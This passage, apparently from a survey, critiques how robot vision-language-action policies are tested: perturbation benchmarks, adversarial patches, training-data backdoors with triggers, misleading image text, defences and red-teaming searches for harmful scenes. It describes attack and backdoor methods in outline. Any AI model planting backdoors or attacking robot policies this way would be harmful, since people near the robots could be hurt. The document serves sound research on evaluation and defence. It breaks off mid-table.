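The absolute losses in these results are hard to interpret. Even the mildest settings lowered most policies' success rates by more than 20 points, including where the change was tiny. For example, π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% under light JPEG compression, which a person would barely notice. It succeeded in 75.5% of rollouts with one extra object on the table, but in 93.0% with five. Each figure comes from 200 rollouts, so chance is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

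Chen and colleagues suggest that task-specific interactions or lucky side effects can produce such reversals. Alternatively, something other than the specific perturbations may lower success in all the perturbed rollouts. Running the perturbation software with every change set to zero would help settle this. Until then, the comparisons between factors and between policies look more trustworthy than the size of the overall drop in success.

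### What the suites vary

LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects, their positions, the wording of instructions, the backgrounds and the task itself. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% in some settings. Moving the target object was especially damaging. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

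Unlike the other changes, changing the task requires the robot to do something else, so a policy that fails this test may still be robust at its original task. *LIBERO-PRO* scores therefore need to be reported separately for each type of change. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official procedure and reports separate results for changes to objects, positions, wording and task, each from 200 rollouts per suite, then averages the four with equal weight.

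Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, criticise most suites for changing one factor at a time, since a real kitchen may differ in several ways at once. Their benchmark has five cumulative levels. The first shifts objects slightly, the second shifts them further, the third rearranges the scene, the fourth adds unfamiliar objects and new colours or textures, and the fifth rewords the instruction. They supply 2,520 new human demonstrations for training, in which several tasks share a scene so that a policy cannot identify the task from the scene alone. They found that performance fell notably as the changes accumulated.

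Fei and colleagues have evidence that combinations matter. They ran OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, 2,000 times per condition, and calculated a measure that they call the compositionality gap. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. Their definition can be rearranged to show that the gap is negative exactly when

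$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

A negative gap means that the retention ratio for both changes together is lower than the product of the two separate ratios. If a new camera angle and image noise each left 80% of the success, the product would be 64%, and a negative gap would mean that less than 64% remained with both. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, so multiplying the ratios from single-factor tests would overestimate how well this policy copes with several changes at once.

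LIBERO-X adds changes cumulatively, so it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. If a policy fails at the fourth level, the cause could be the unfamiliar object, the rearranged scene or the combination of the two.

Instead of LIBERO, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 perturbations, with 200 rollouts for each pairing of task and perturbation. One condition applies all the changes together. The paper also reports strong correlations between results in simulation and on real robots.

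The study's four instruction tests use a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random English words, and no instruction at all. If the instruction is for a different task but the success predicate still checks the original one, a high retention ratio is a bad sign, because it means the robot did not do what it was told. The study found that ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions, was largely unaffected by changes to the instruction but was less robust than π0.5 to visual changes. ACT's stable performance when the instruction changed should not count as a strength unless the result comes from the paraphrases alone.

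| Suite | What varies | How changes combine | How severity is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera, starting pose, instruction, light, background, noise, layout | Mostly one factor at a time | Five levels, by how many of four policies succeed |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects, positions, instruction, task, background | Singly or together, except for task changes | Designers' limit for each type of change |
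| LIBERO-X | Positions, arrangement, objects, instruction | Each level adds to the one before | Five levels set by the designers |
| LIBERO-MOR | Image, instruction, proprioception, movement, physical scene | One at a time | Three numerical settings per factor |
| Colosseum V2 | Appearance, camera, instruction, object size and position | One at a time, plus all together | Set by the designers |

### Whether the averages mean anything

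The averages from all of these suites depend on design choices that could easily have been different. There is no natural way to weigh 5 centimetres of camera movement against an image that is 40% covered, and no obvious reason for ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations to affect the image and only two the physical scene. A designer could lower every policy's average by making the strongest setting stronger, or change the ranking by adding more perturbations of a kind that one policy handles well.

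The scores for π0.5 vary widely between tests. It averaged 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.7% on LIBERO-MOR, and succeeded in 38% of rollouts when objects were moved in LIBERO-PRO's goal suite. These figures may come from different trained versions of the model, and no single figure measures its overall robustness.

LIBERO-Plus has a further complication because its designers used the policies' own results to build it. They removed variants that all or most policies solved, and graded the rest by how many of four policies succeeded. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang and colleagues criticise this grading as potentially biased and hard to interpret. Selecting variants this way also makes the benchmark a little like red teaming, which searches for failures. The filtering doesn't seem to have changed the scores much, though. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from a changed starting pose was 37.2% in the first experiments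 and 31.9% on the final benchmark, and the differences for the other factors were smaller.

Chen and colleagues give the best reply. They treat the average as a summary of one stated mixture of tests, weighted equally for transparency, and publish the separate results so that readers can choose their own weights. For example, a reader whose robot has a slow network connection can look only at the results for delayed movements, and one who knows that the camera mount will never slip by more than a centimetre can use the results from the mildest camera setting.

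This reply works well for CogACT and AVA-VLA, because CogACT had the higher perturbed success rate in all five groups and no reweighting of the groups can put AVA-VLA ahead. It works less well for CogACT and another policy, TBD-VLA. TBD-VLA leads by 59.5% to 58.3% in the published average, but CogACT leads by 56.5% to 54.6% if only the image, instruction and proprioception groups are counted, with equal weight. Neither policy is more robust in general, so the choice between them depends on which perturbations are likely.

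Even the group results depend on which tests each group includes. AVA-VLA trails CogACT on instructions largely because of the test with irrelevant clauses, where it succeeded in about 1% of rollouts. Without that test, it would lead CogACT on instructions, although CogACT would still lead overall.

Publishing the separate results doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reader who wants to predict failures in use also needs to know how often each condition will occur. The mixtures in these suites were chosen by judgement, not from records of what happens in homes or factories. A perturbed success rate is therefore a fair way to compare policies on the same test, but a poor forecast of how often a robot will fail in use. Like any success rate, it also has sampling error.

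### What happens in the rollouts that still succeed

Higham and colleagues looked only at successful rollouts, with and without the LIBERO-Plus changes, and measured how the robot moved. They recorded how long each rollout took, how far the arm travelled, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, and they estimated it from four consecutive positions $x$ of the robot's hand, with $\Delta t$ equal to a tenth of a second:

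$$\text{jerk}_t = \frac{\lVert (x_{t+3} - x_t) - 3\,(x_{t+2} - x_{t+1}) \rVert}{(\Delta t)^3}$$

High jerk can wear out the arm and makes its movements harder for people nearby to predict.

With a changed camera on LIBERO's spatial suite, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often, in 69.7% and 68.0% of rollouts. But the successful rollouts of π0.5 took 22.5% longer than normal for the typical task, with 24.1% more jerk and 37.8% more gripper movement. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2%, 3.2% and 2.5%. One π0.5 rollout counted as a success even though the arm dropped the bowl and picked it up again before putting it on the plate.

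Success tended to fall more when movement changed more. Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, the rank correlation between the loss of success and the increase in gripper movement was 0.56, and for average jerk it was 0.43. These correlations are moderate, so the success rate gives some indication of how the movement changed but can't replace measuring it.

Comparing only successful rollouts probably makes the policies seem steadier than they are. Higham and colleagues point out that a policy may normally recover from a missed grasp but fail to under perturbation. Rollouts with missed grasps would then drop out of the comparison. Slower movement can also cause failure if the step limit is tight. LIBERO-MOR stops every rollout after 220 steps, whereas the original LIBERO allows 600, so some of the rollouts that failed in LIBERO-MOR may have needed more time.

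### Why lost success is not evidence of harm

All five suites score task completion, so their results don't show whether a failing robot did any damage. The arm that reaches for the missing salad dressing does no harm if its gripper closes on empty air, but the same movement might break a glass standing there.

Higham and colleagues measure quantities more closely related to harm, but they set no limits for them. An arm with 24% more jerk may still be moving gently. Extra gripper movement may mean that the robot dropped something or only that it needed a second attempt at a grasp, and they note that distinguishing the two would require checks designed for each task. For the bowl, such a check could record whether it fell, from what height and what it hit.

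## Tests against a deliberate attacker

A flat square of colours computed to make a policy fail can lower its success rate much further than ordinary clutter on the table does. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA on simulated LIBERO tasks in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The policy succeeded in 75% of normal rollouts, in 53% with a square of random colours in the camera image, and in none with a computed square. The threat model should state what the attacker needs, because whether anyone could do this to a robot in a real kitchen depends on it.

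### Knowledge, access and goal

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, uses four levels to describe how much an attacker knows about a policy: none, black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box attacker sees only the policy's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the robot's movements. Grey-box covers the cases in between.

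An attacker's access is what they can change, which could be the camera image, the physical scene, the instruction or the training data. Their goal may be to cause any failure, or to make the robot take one particular action.

An attacker can know little about a policy and still have a lot of access to the robot. *BadWAM* (2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't need the weights and sees only the policy's output actions, but can alter the robot's observations. Somebody with a printed sticker lacks that access, but may need the weights of some policy to compute the sticker's pattern.

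The test has the same form under any threat model, which is to find the input that best serves the attacker within a stated budget:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \Pr[\,G \mid \pi, \delta\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\delta$ the attacker's change, and $G$ the event that a rollout ends the way the attacker wants. The budget $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, such as every pattern that fits in a square of a given size. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked rollouts in which $G$ happens.

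Attackers can't try every attack the budget allows, and running a full set of rollouts for each candidate would take too long. They therefore usually optimise a quantity that is faster to compute, such as how much a pattern changes the policy's internal representation of the image, and run rollouts only to measure the result. The measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve with the same budget.

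Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran nine attack methods under one protocol on 40 LIBERO tasks and three policies (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast). PGD, an older method, froze OpenVLA's arm in 17% of rollouts, while the newer FreezeVLA froze it in 95%. Testing with PGD alone would have made the policy seem fairly robust.

### Why attack success needs an unattacked run

For attacks meant to make the task fail, AttackVLA defines the attack success rate as one minus the task success rate. A policy that always fails would therefore have a 100% attack success rate even without an attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's own limitations may cause some of the failures, and call for a more refined evaluation.

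The main paper gives no success rate for the original policies without an attack. It does give one for copies that Li and colleagues trained with a hidden backdoor and then ran without the trigger that activates it. That rate is a rough baseline for two of the patch attacks, UADA and TMA.

| Policy | Attack | Failures with the patch | Failures of the backdoored copy without its trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
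| OpenVLA, simulated | TMA | 100.0% | 12.4% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | TMA | 54.7% | 39.0% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | UADA | 39.5% | 39.0% |
| π0-fast, simulated | TMA | 24.8% | 24.5% |
| π0-fast, real Franka arm | TMA | 42.5% | 40.0% |

The attack on OpenVLA clearly worked, but the last three rows are compatible with patches that had almost no effect. The baseline is imperfect because backdoor training may have made the copies worse at their ordinary tasks. If it did, the patches had more effect than the table suggests. But the 42.5% is the only figure AttackVLA reports for a printed patch on a real arm, and we can't tell whether the patch did anything until somebody runs the same policy without it.

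Freezing rates also need to be compared with the rate without an attack. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenVLA met the criterion for freezing in 25.0% of rollouts with no patch, 67.3% under a black-box patch attack, and 82.0% under a white-box patch attack. The patches therefore added about 42 and 57 percentage points, respectively.

The paper also concludes from this comparison that the optimised pattern caused the freezing, not just the presence of a patch. A baseline with no patch can't show this, because a patch of any colours might distract the policy. Testing the claim requires a second control, a patch of random colours.

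### Patches with both controls

Two of the patch studies include both controls. Xu and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each of 40 LIBERO tasks, with three random seeds. Their attacker has the weights of the policy's image and instruction encoders, but not those of the rest of the policy, and tries to make the task fail in any way.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a patch computed on one policy transfers to others. The attacker has full access to FastWAM and computes a single patch on it. The attacker then uses that patch against four other policies, without having used their weights or behaviour to compute it. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are *world action models*, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Each figure from this study comes from 400 rollouts on the same 40 tasks. Success rates are averages over LIBERO's four suites, rounded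 to whole percentages.

| Study | Policy | No patch | Random colours | Computed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 75 | 53 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 86 | 35 |
| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 85 | 81 | 54 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | FastWAM | 96 | 62 | 35 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | LaWAM | 99 | 92 | 42 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Cosmos Policy | 99 | 86 | 41 |
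| Liu, Lin and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 88 | 49 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | π0 | 93 | 76 | 24 |

Under attack, the four policies that the second attacker had never seen had failure rates of 51% to 76%. Liu, Lin and colleagues also computed a second version of the patch, whose results differed by at most five percentage points.

The random colours cause much of the damage in some losses. FastWAM lost 33 points to them and another 27 to the computed pattern, so more than half of its loss required no calculation by an attacker. In the same study, π0 lost 17 points to the random colours and another 52 to the computed pattern.

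π0 did better than OpenVLA-OFT under the attack in the first study but much worse under the attack in the second. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 resists patches because its original training included images from a wrist camera, but that explanation looks weaker given that π0 did worse than OpenVLA-OFT against a different patch. The two studies also differed in where the patches were placed and may have used different trained versions of π0.

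Liu, Lin and colleagues then tested whether the attacker could choose which object the robot fails to handle. In the six tasks that involve two movable objects, they moved the patch to the second object. Only 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded, and in 253 of the 290 failures (87%) the robot had finished handling the first object.

This is good evidence that the patch disrupts what happens near it. It's weaker evidence that the attacker can choose which object the robot fails on, because a robot that handles two objects in turn and fails late has probably already finished with the first. The experiment also has no random-colour control, which matters because random colours alone cut FastWAM's success on LIBERO's long tasks from 93% to 42% in the main experiment.

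### Misleading text and impossible instructions

An attacker can also mislead a policy through the meaning of the text it sees or the instructions it receives. *VLA-Risk*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, has 296 scenarios, 176 for manipulation and 120 for driving. The attacker either overlays misleading text on the camera image or changes a few words to make the instruction impossible, for instance by giving one object two incompatible colours. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need to try out different changes, since the benchmark's designers selected the ones that worked best.

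Misleading text in the image reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO tasks from 57.5–82.0%, depending on the task group, to 21.5–39.0%. π0's success rate at choosing a painting that fits a description fell from 57.8% to 34.4–42.2%. Neither model was tested with neutral text as a control, so the effect of the words' meaning cannot be separated from the effect of covering part of the image. There were also no tests on physical robots.

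The submission reports average attack success rates of 38.9% for images and 64.0% for instructions, and concludes that instruction attacks do more damage. But it uses a different formula for each:

$$ASR_{\text{image}} = \frac{SR_{\text{clean}} - SR_{\text{attacked}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad ASR_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{SR_{\text{attacked}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}$$

The attack success rate is one minus the retention ratio for image attacks, but the retention ratio itself for instruction attacks. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 82.0% to 71.0% when the instruction became impossible. The instruction formula gives an attack success rate of 86.6%, whereas the image formula would give 13.4%.

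The instruction formula has a purpose, because a robot that carries on after an impossible order has arguably failed. But it doesn't measure damage to performance, and a policy that ignored its instructions completely would score 100%. Both averages also include driving, where attack success means an increase in the error of the predicted path. With driving excluded and the image formula used throughout, the policies lost 37% of their success to misleading text and 31% to impossible instructions, which reverses the conclusion.

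### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with part of the training data so that the policy works normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object in view. Testing for a backdoor requires rollouts with and without the trigger, and a comparison policy trained on untampered data. The comparison policy is needed to tell whether the tampering reduced ordinary performance, since a drop could reveal the attack.

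AttackVLA covers backdoors with different goals. BadVLA is meant only to make the task fail, and it did so in 98% to 100% of triggered rollouts on all three policies. BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues designed themselves, is meant to make the arm carry out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. It succeeded in 75% of rollouts on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast, though another table in the paper gives the last figure as 43%. On LIBERO's longest tasks, its average success rate was 28%.

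Without the trigger, the same policies completed 88%, 61% and 76% of their ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues call this standard performance, but the main paper has no figures for untampered policies to support that.

On the real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA produced the chosen sequence in 50% of trials, and the policy completed 60% of its ordinary tasks. The 50% is more convincing than the 42.5% for the printed patch, because a policy often fails by accident but is very unlikely to accidentally pick up a piece of fried chicken and drop it in the bin when its ordinary task is to put a cup on a plate.

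### Failure, control and harm

A high attack success rate, like any score based on task completion, doesn't show whether the robot did harm. FreezeVLA also froze the arm in 73% of rollouts on SpatialVLA and 60% on π0-fast, but a frozen arm usually hurts nobody. By contrast, AttackVLA's pictures from the Franka trials show the arm crashing into the bin during the printed-patch attack.

The degree of control an attacker has over the robot also doesn't show how much harm the attack can do. Making the robot put the chicken in the bin takes precise control but only wastes food, while a much cruder attack that makes the arm lunge could injure a person. None of the four studies includes collisions, contact forces or other limit violations in its main results. ANNIE-Bench does count violations of safety rules under attack, so its rates are more relevant to injury.

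### Whether the results matter for deployment

These results should be taken seriously mainly because the access an attacker needs is often easy to get. Many robot developers start from a public base model and train it further for their own tasks, so an attacker can download the same base model. Xu and colleagues tested this case by computing patches on base models and using them against the further-trained versions.

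OpenVLA failed in 75% of rollouts with the square the attacker had calculated, against 47% with a square of random colours. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 30% and 14% respectively, and π0 in 24% and 19%. The attacker's calculation therefore added only about five percentage points to the failure rate of π0, the most resistant of the three.

The attackers in these studies also have advantages that someone attacking a robot in a home would lack. Xu and colleagues pasted separate patches into the images from the main camera and the wrist camera, an effect that no single sticker could reproduce. An attacker who can alter both images probably already has access to the robot's computer, and may have simpler ways to do damage. Liu, Lin and colleagues placed one patch in the simulated scene, so both cameras see the same object, but their attacker knows the exact camera settings and object positions. The patch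 is also 25 centimetres square, so it would be easy to notice, although people might mistake it for a place mat. When it lay elsewhere on the table, success rates stayed between 50% and 91%.

Tampering with training data may be easier than it sounds. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers typically train on demonstrations from many sources, which may be unvetted.

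BackdoorVLA's trigger normally needs both an object in view and a phrase in the instruction, but an attacker who can write the instruction could often just ask the robot for the action directly. A trigger that needs only the object is more worrying. In simulation, the object alone produced the attacker's chosen action sequence in 46% of rollouts on average, compared with 67% for the phrase alone.

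There is little evidence from real arms. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a printed patch has to work at whatever angles, distances and lighting the camera encounters. TabVLA, a backdoor that makes the gripper open, had a 94% success rate on simulated π0-fast with a visual trigger but 20% on the Franka arm. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no rates. In the hardware trial in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the patch stood on a rigid support and roughly faced the camera, which is close to the best case for an attacker in a real scene.

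Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attack research and 61 of defence research up to August 2026. They warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not the probability of an attack.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Xu and colleagues tried to protect OpenVLA by retraining its image encoder to represent patched and unpatched images alike. The failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to 66%, while the rate without any patch rose by only about 1.5 points, to 27%. The rate with a randomly coloured patch was also 27%, so such patches had essentially no effect on the retrained policy. But it still failed in 78% of rollouts under UADA, an attack not used in the retraining.

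Tests of defences, like tests of attacks, need a run without an attack for comparison. One of the defences in AttackVLA added a protective text to every instruction, which reduced both BackdoorVLA's success rate and ordinary task success to zero. Using a language model to screen instructions for triggers reduced BackdoorVLA's rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%, and adding noise to the images made no difference. According to *Detect and Suppress* (2026), compressing or blurring the image gives only limited protection against patches.

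Newer results against existing attacks look better. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), six patch attacks reduced the success rate to between 0% and 10%, and a detector that intervenes when it finds an attack raised it to between 42% and 75%. The six include UADA and TMA, which were designed to attack policies without this detector. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for a patch that both disrupts the robot and escapes detection, so these results give only an upper bound on the protection against such an attacker.

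The same caution applies to the retrained encoder, because Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their patches against it. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who had the new weights could probably raise the failure rate back above 66%.

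## Red teaming: searching for the conditions that break a policy

Red teaming searches for conditions that break a policy and that the designers of a fixed test may not think of. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a knife on the rim of a bowl in a simulated LIBERO task in which the robot had to put the bowl on the stove. The robot picked up the knife instead and carried it for the rest of the task. Unlike a computed patch, a knife could end up on a bowl in a kitchen by accident.

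### The search loop

The tester proposes a condition that ordinary use could produce, then runs the policy in it or predicts what would happen. If the policy fails, the tester keeps the condition and uses it to decide what to try next. In symbols, the search looks for

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c \in F} \; SR(\pi, c)$$

where $SR(\pi, c)$ is the success rate of policy $\pi$ under condition $c$, and $F$ is the set of plausible conditions. A search for harm maximises the rate of safety violations instead.

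This search differs from a perturbation test because it uses earlier results, and from an attack because it is restricted to $F$. Its findings therefore depend heavily on which conditions the tester includes in $F$. If some of them would never occur in practice, the search will probably end up on those, because strange conditions often break policies.

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and its use in robotics varies. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) uses it for people and chatbots questioning a robot's planning model, and does not involve a learned policy. Of the four methods described below, only RedVLA searches mainly for harm. The other three search for task failure by varying the instruction, the look of the scene or the shape of an object.

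### Instructions that a user might give

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4o to write the robot's instructions. GPT-4o receives a camera image of the scene, a short label for the task and a request for instructions that would challenge the robot. On CALVIN, it writes five batches of ten instructions for each task, and the program keeps the most varied batch. A simulated robot tries every instruction in that batch, and those it fails to carry out go into the next prompt as examples to imitate.

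The policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded in about 90% of rollouts with CALVIN's own instructions, 67% when GPT-4o simply rephrased them, and 53% with the red-team instructions. On RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suggest this happened because RLBench's training instructions follow templates and rarely vary. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76% to 31% when picking up a Coke can.

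The RLBench and OpenVLA results used no feedback because the first batch of instructions already caused so many failures. They therefore show the effect of asking a language model for difficult wording, but do not measure how much the search itself adds.

Only the prompt keeps the instructions plausible, and it doesn't always work. "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" is ordinary English, and 3D-Diffuser never opened the drawer when given that instruction. But few people would ask a robot to find a light source and "suppress its glow". One of the worst-scoring instructions, listed under the task of pushing something into a drawer, only tells the robot to find the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that followed it exactly would fail the success predicate. The listing may be a mistake, since Karnik and colleagues discuss the same sentence elsewhere as an instruction to open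 the drawer. If it isn't, some of the measured failures come from errors in the test rather than from the policy.

They also looked briefly for harm, which they defined as objects falling off the table. In one example, the instruction was to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place, and at least one object ended up on the floor. They give four such examples but don't report how often objects fell.

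### Forecasting failures from edited photographs

Running a policy on a real robot in every proposed condition is slow, and somebody has to set up each condition. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the results instead. They studied two differently designed policies for grasping objects with a real arm, each of which succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They listed twelve changes to those conditions: three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

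For each change, an image-editing model alters photographs of ordinary starting scenes, for example by adding a person beside the table. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. The program then measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary images in the policy's internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of unedited images flagged matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The forecast for change $f$ is

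$$\widehat{SR}_f = 1 - \frac{\text{edited images flagged}}{\text{all edited images}}$$

If 90 of 100 edited images are flagged as unfamiliar, the predicted success rate is 10%. The method assumes that failed grasps increase at the same rate as unfamiliar images. This isn't guaranteed, so the forecasts needed to be checked on hardware.

Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 real trials, with at least 20 for each policy under each change. The forecast success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The team describes errors of this size as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials. That seems right for the first policy, but the second policy's error seems too large for chance alone. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials will be off by about 9 points on average, which is about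 half of 19.

The predicted ranking of the changes is probably more useful than the exact forecasts. Its rank correlation with the measured ranking was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. The method predicted this order correctly, though someone guessing from the training data, which contained many object positions, could easily have expected the opposite.

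The method isn't yet a full search, because the researchers chose all twelve changes at the start. They suggest a version with several rounds as future work. The method also can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

### Changing the shape of an object

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. The search starts from a 3D model of an ordinary object. GPT-4o or a person picks some points on its surface to move and others to hold still, and software bends the rest of the surface smoothly between them. The software makes a batch of deformed versions and tests the policy on each in simulation, from many starting positions. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, shifts a random selection of their points, and repeats.

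The test used 22 household objects and Contact-GraspNet, a program that chooses where to grasp. The worst shape the directed search found for each object cut the grasp success rate by 76% on average, relative to the original shape. The worst random deformation of the same kind cut it by 65%. The directed search also reached severe failures in fewer rounds. But most of the loss seems to come from trying many shapes and reporting the worst, which random testing can do too.

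Reporting the worst shape can also exaggerate the loss in success rate. Each rate comes from a limited number of simulated attempts, so a shape whose rate came out low partly by chance is more likely to be ranked worst. A new set of attempts on the same shape removes this bias, and the trials on real arms provided one.

Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two deformed USB plugs and had a robot arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded in 90% of attempts with the ordinary plug, but only 22.5% and 55% with the deformed ones, close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. In grasping tests with 20 attempts per object, the success rate fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. These failures are not artefacts of the simulator.

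It's less clear how plausible the shapes are. Keeping the metal end of the plug fixed helps, since real USB plugs come in many housings. Goel and colleagues also ran a version of the search that limits how far the chosen points can move on average, and the loss in grasping success was still 58%. But small deformations aren't necessarily common, and the researchers did not compare the shapes with objects that people own.

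### Placing a hazard in the robot's way

RedVLA adds a single hazard to an ordinary LIBERO scene and leaves the instruction unchanged. A person runs a stand-in policy in the scene, and software marks where the gripper travels, closes or repeatedly moves up and down. The person puts a knife, a wine bottle or another object in one of those places and adjusts it until the stand-in policy causes the intended kind of harm. A reviewer checks that the robot could still complete the task safely. The team built 135 scenes this way, taking three to five minutes on each.

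The second stage is automatic and repeats for up to ten rounds. It runs the policy under test, and if no harm occurs, it moves the hazard:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha \, \frac{x^{*} - p_k}{\lVert x^{*} - p_k \rVert}$$

Here $p_k$ is the hazard's position after $k$ moves, and $\alpha$ is normally one centimetre. For a collision, $x^{*}$ is the point where the robot's hand came closest to the hazard. For a grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. The tester needs only to watch the robot's movements and can do so without the policy's weights.

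Zhang and colleagues call the rate of harm an attack success rate, although there is no attacker. This rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5, and the success-but-unsafe rate for π0.5 was 64%. They also tested a real Franka arm, placing a knife on the object to be picked up and cups along the arm's path. The rate of harm was above 80%, with ten trials per task.

When the hazard is a wine bottle, the search mostly just moves the bottle into the arm's path. The result shows that the policies, unlike a person, don't steer around it. This is a weakness, but any collision with the bottle counts as harm, so some of the recorded harm may be mild.

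Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable policies tend to be more vulnerable. Their averages overstate this trend because they weight ten groups of scenes equally, although the groups range from three scenes to 35. Weighting every scene equally gives a rate of about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5. Much of the original gap comes from 14 scenes where harm requires a sequence of steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it. A weak policy rarely completes such a sequence, just as some arms in the pushing test missed the bowl.

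### Why a searched failure rate is not a failure rate in use

How often a robot fails in use depends partly on how common the scenes it fails in are, which a search's failure rate doesn't measure. Suppose, in an invented example, that a search produces 100 scenes and a robot fails in 40 of them. If scenes like these make up one in ten of those the robot meets at home, they add 4 percentage points to its failure rate, or about two failures a day for a robot that does 50 tasks a day. If they make up one in 10,000, they add 0.004 points, or about one failure in 500 days.

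The failure rate in use is

$$P(\text{failure}) = q \times 0.40 + (1 - q) \times r$$

where $q$ is the share of everyday scenes that resemble the searched ones and $r$ is the failure rate in all other scenes. The search measures neither $q$ nor $r$. Even the 0.40 may be too high for scenes of that general kind. If the tester kept the knife positions that caused trouble, a knife left near a bowl at random would probably cause fewer failures.

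π0 caused one of the listed harms in 0.5% of rollouts in ordinary LIBERO scenes, but in 93.2% of rollouts in scenes from RedVLA's search. A real kitchen probably has more knives lying around than LIBERO's tables but rarely has one exactly where the gripper will close, so neither figure predicts how often π0 would cause harm there.

Estimating $q$ would require records of what homes look like when a robot starts a task, including how often a knife lies within a few centimetres of the object the robot has to fetch. None of the four studies collected such records. Karnik and colleagues note that some of the instructions that failed are common in daily use, including a plain request to pick up a blue cube, but they have no counts of the instructions people give robots.

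A failure found by search can justify action even without an estimate of $q$. If a robot will pick up a knife by the blade and swing it across a table where people sit, one confirmed case is reason enough to fix it. Frequency matters more for minor failures, such as not getting a plug into its socket, because developers have to choose which of many to work on first.

As with attacks, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the robot is safe. RedVLA, for example, can find only the harms its designers listed in advance.

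### Comparing policies on found failures

Comparing two policies on the same set of failure scenes is unfair if the scenes were found by searching against only one of them. Suppose policies A and B each fail in 10% of ordinary scenes, and their failures are independent. If a tester collects 100 scenes in which A always fails and runs B on them, B will fail in about ten and look far better than A, although the two are equally good.

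The instructions that Karnik and colleagues found by testing 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of another policy, GR-1, so the two share some weaknesses. We can't tell which policy handles unusual wording better, because nobody ran 3D-Diffuser on instructions found by testing GR-1.

A fresh search for each policy avoids this bias, but the result depends on how hard the tester searches. A policy that passes ten rounds might fail in the eleventh. Each policy is also tested on different scenes. RedVLA's results include both kinds of comparison. All figures are percentages of runs in which the harm occurred.

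| Policy | Fresh search, up to ten rounds | Scenes refined on the same policy, one run | Scenes refined on OpenVLA, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
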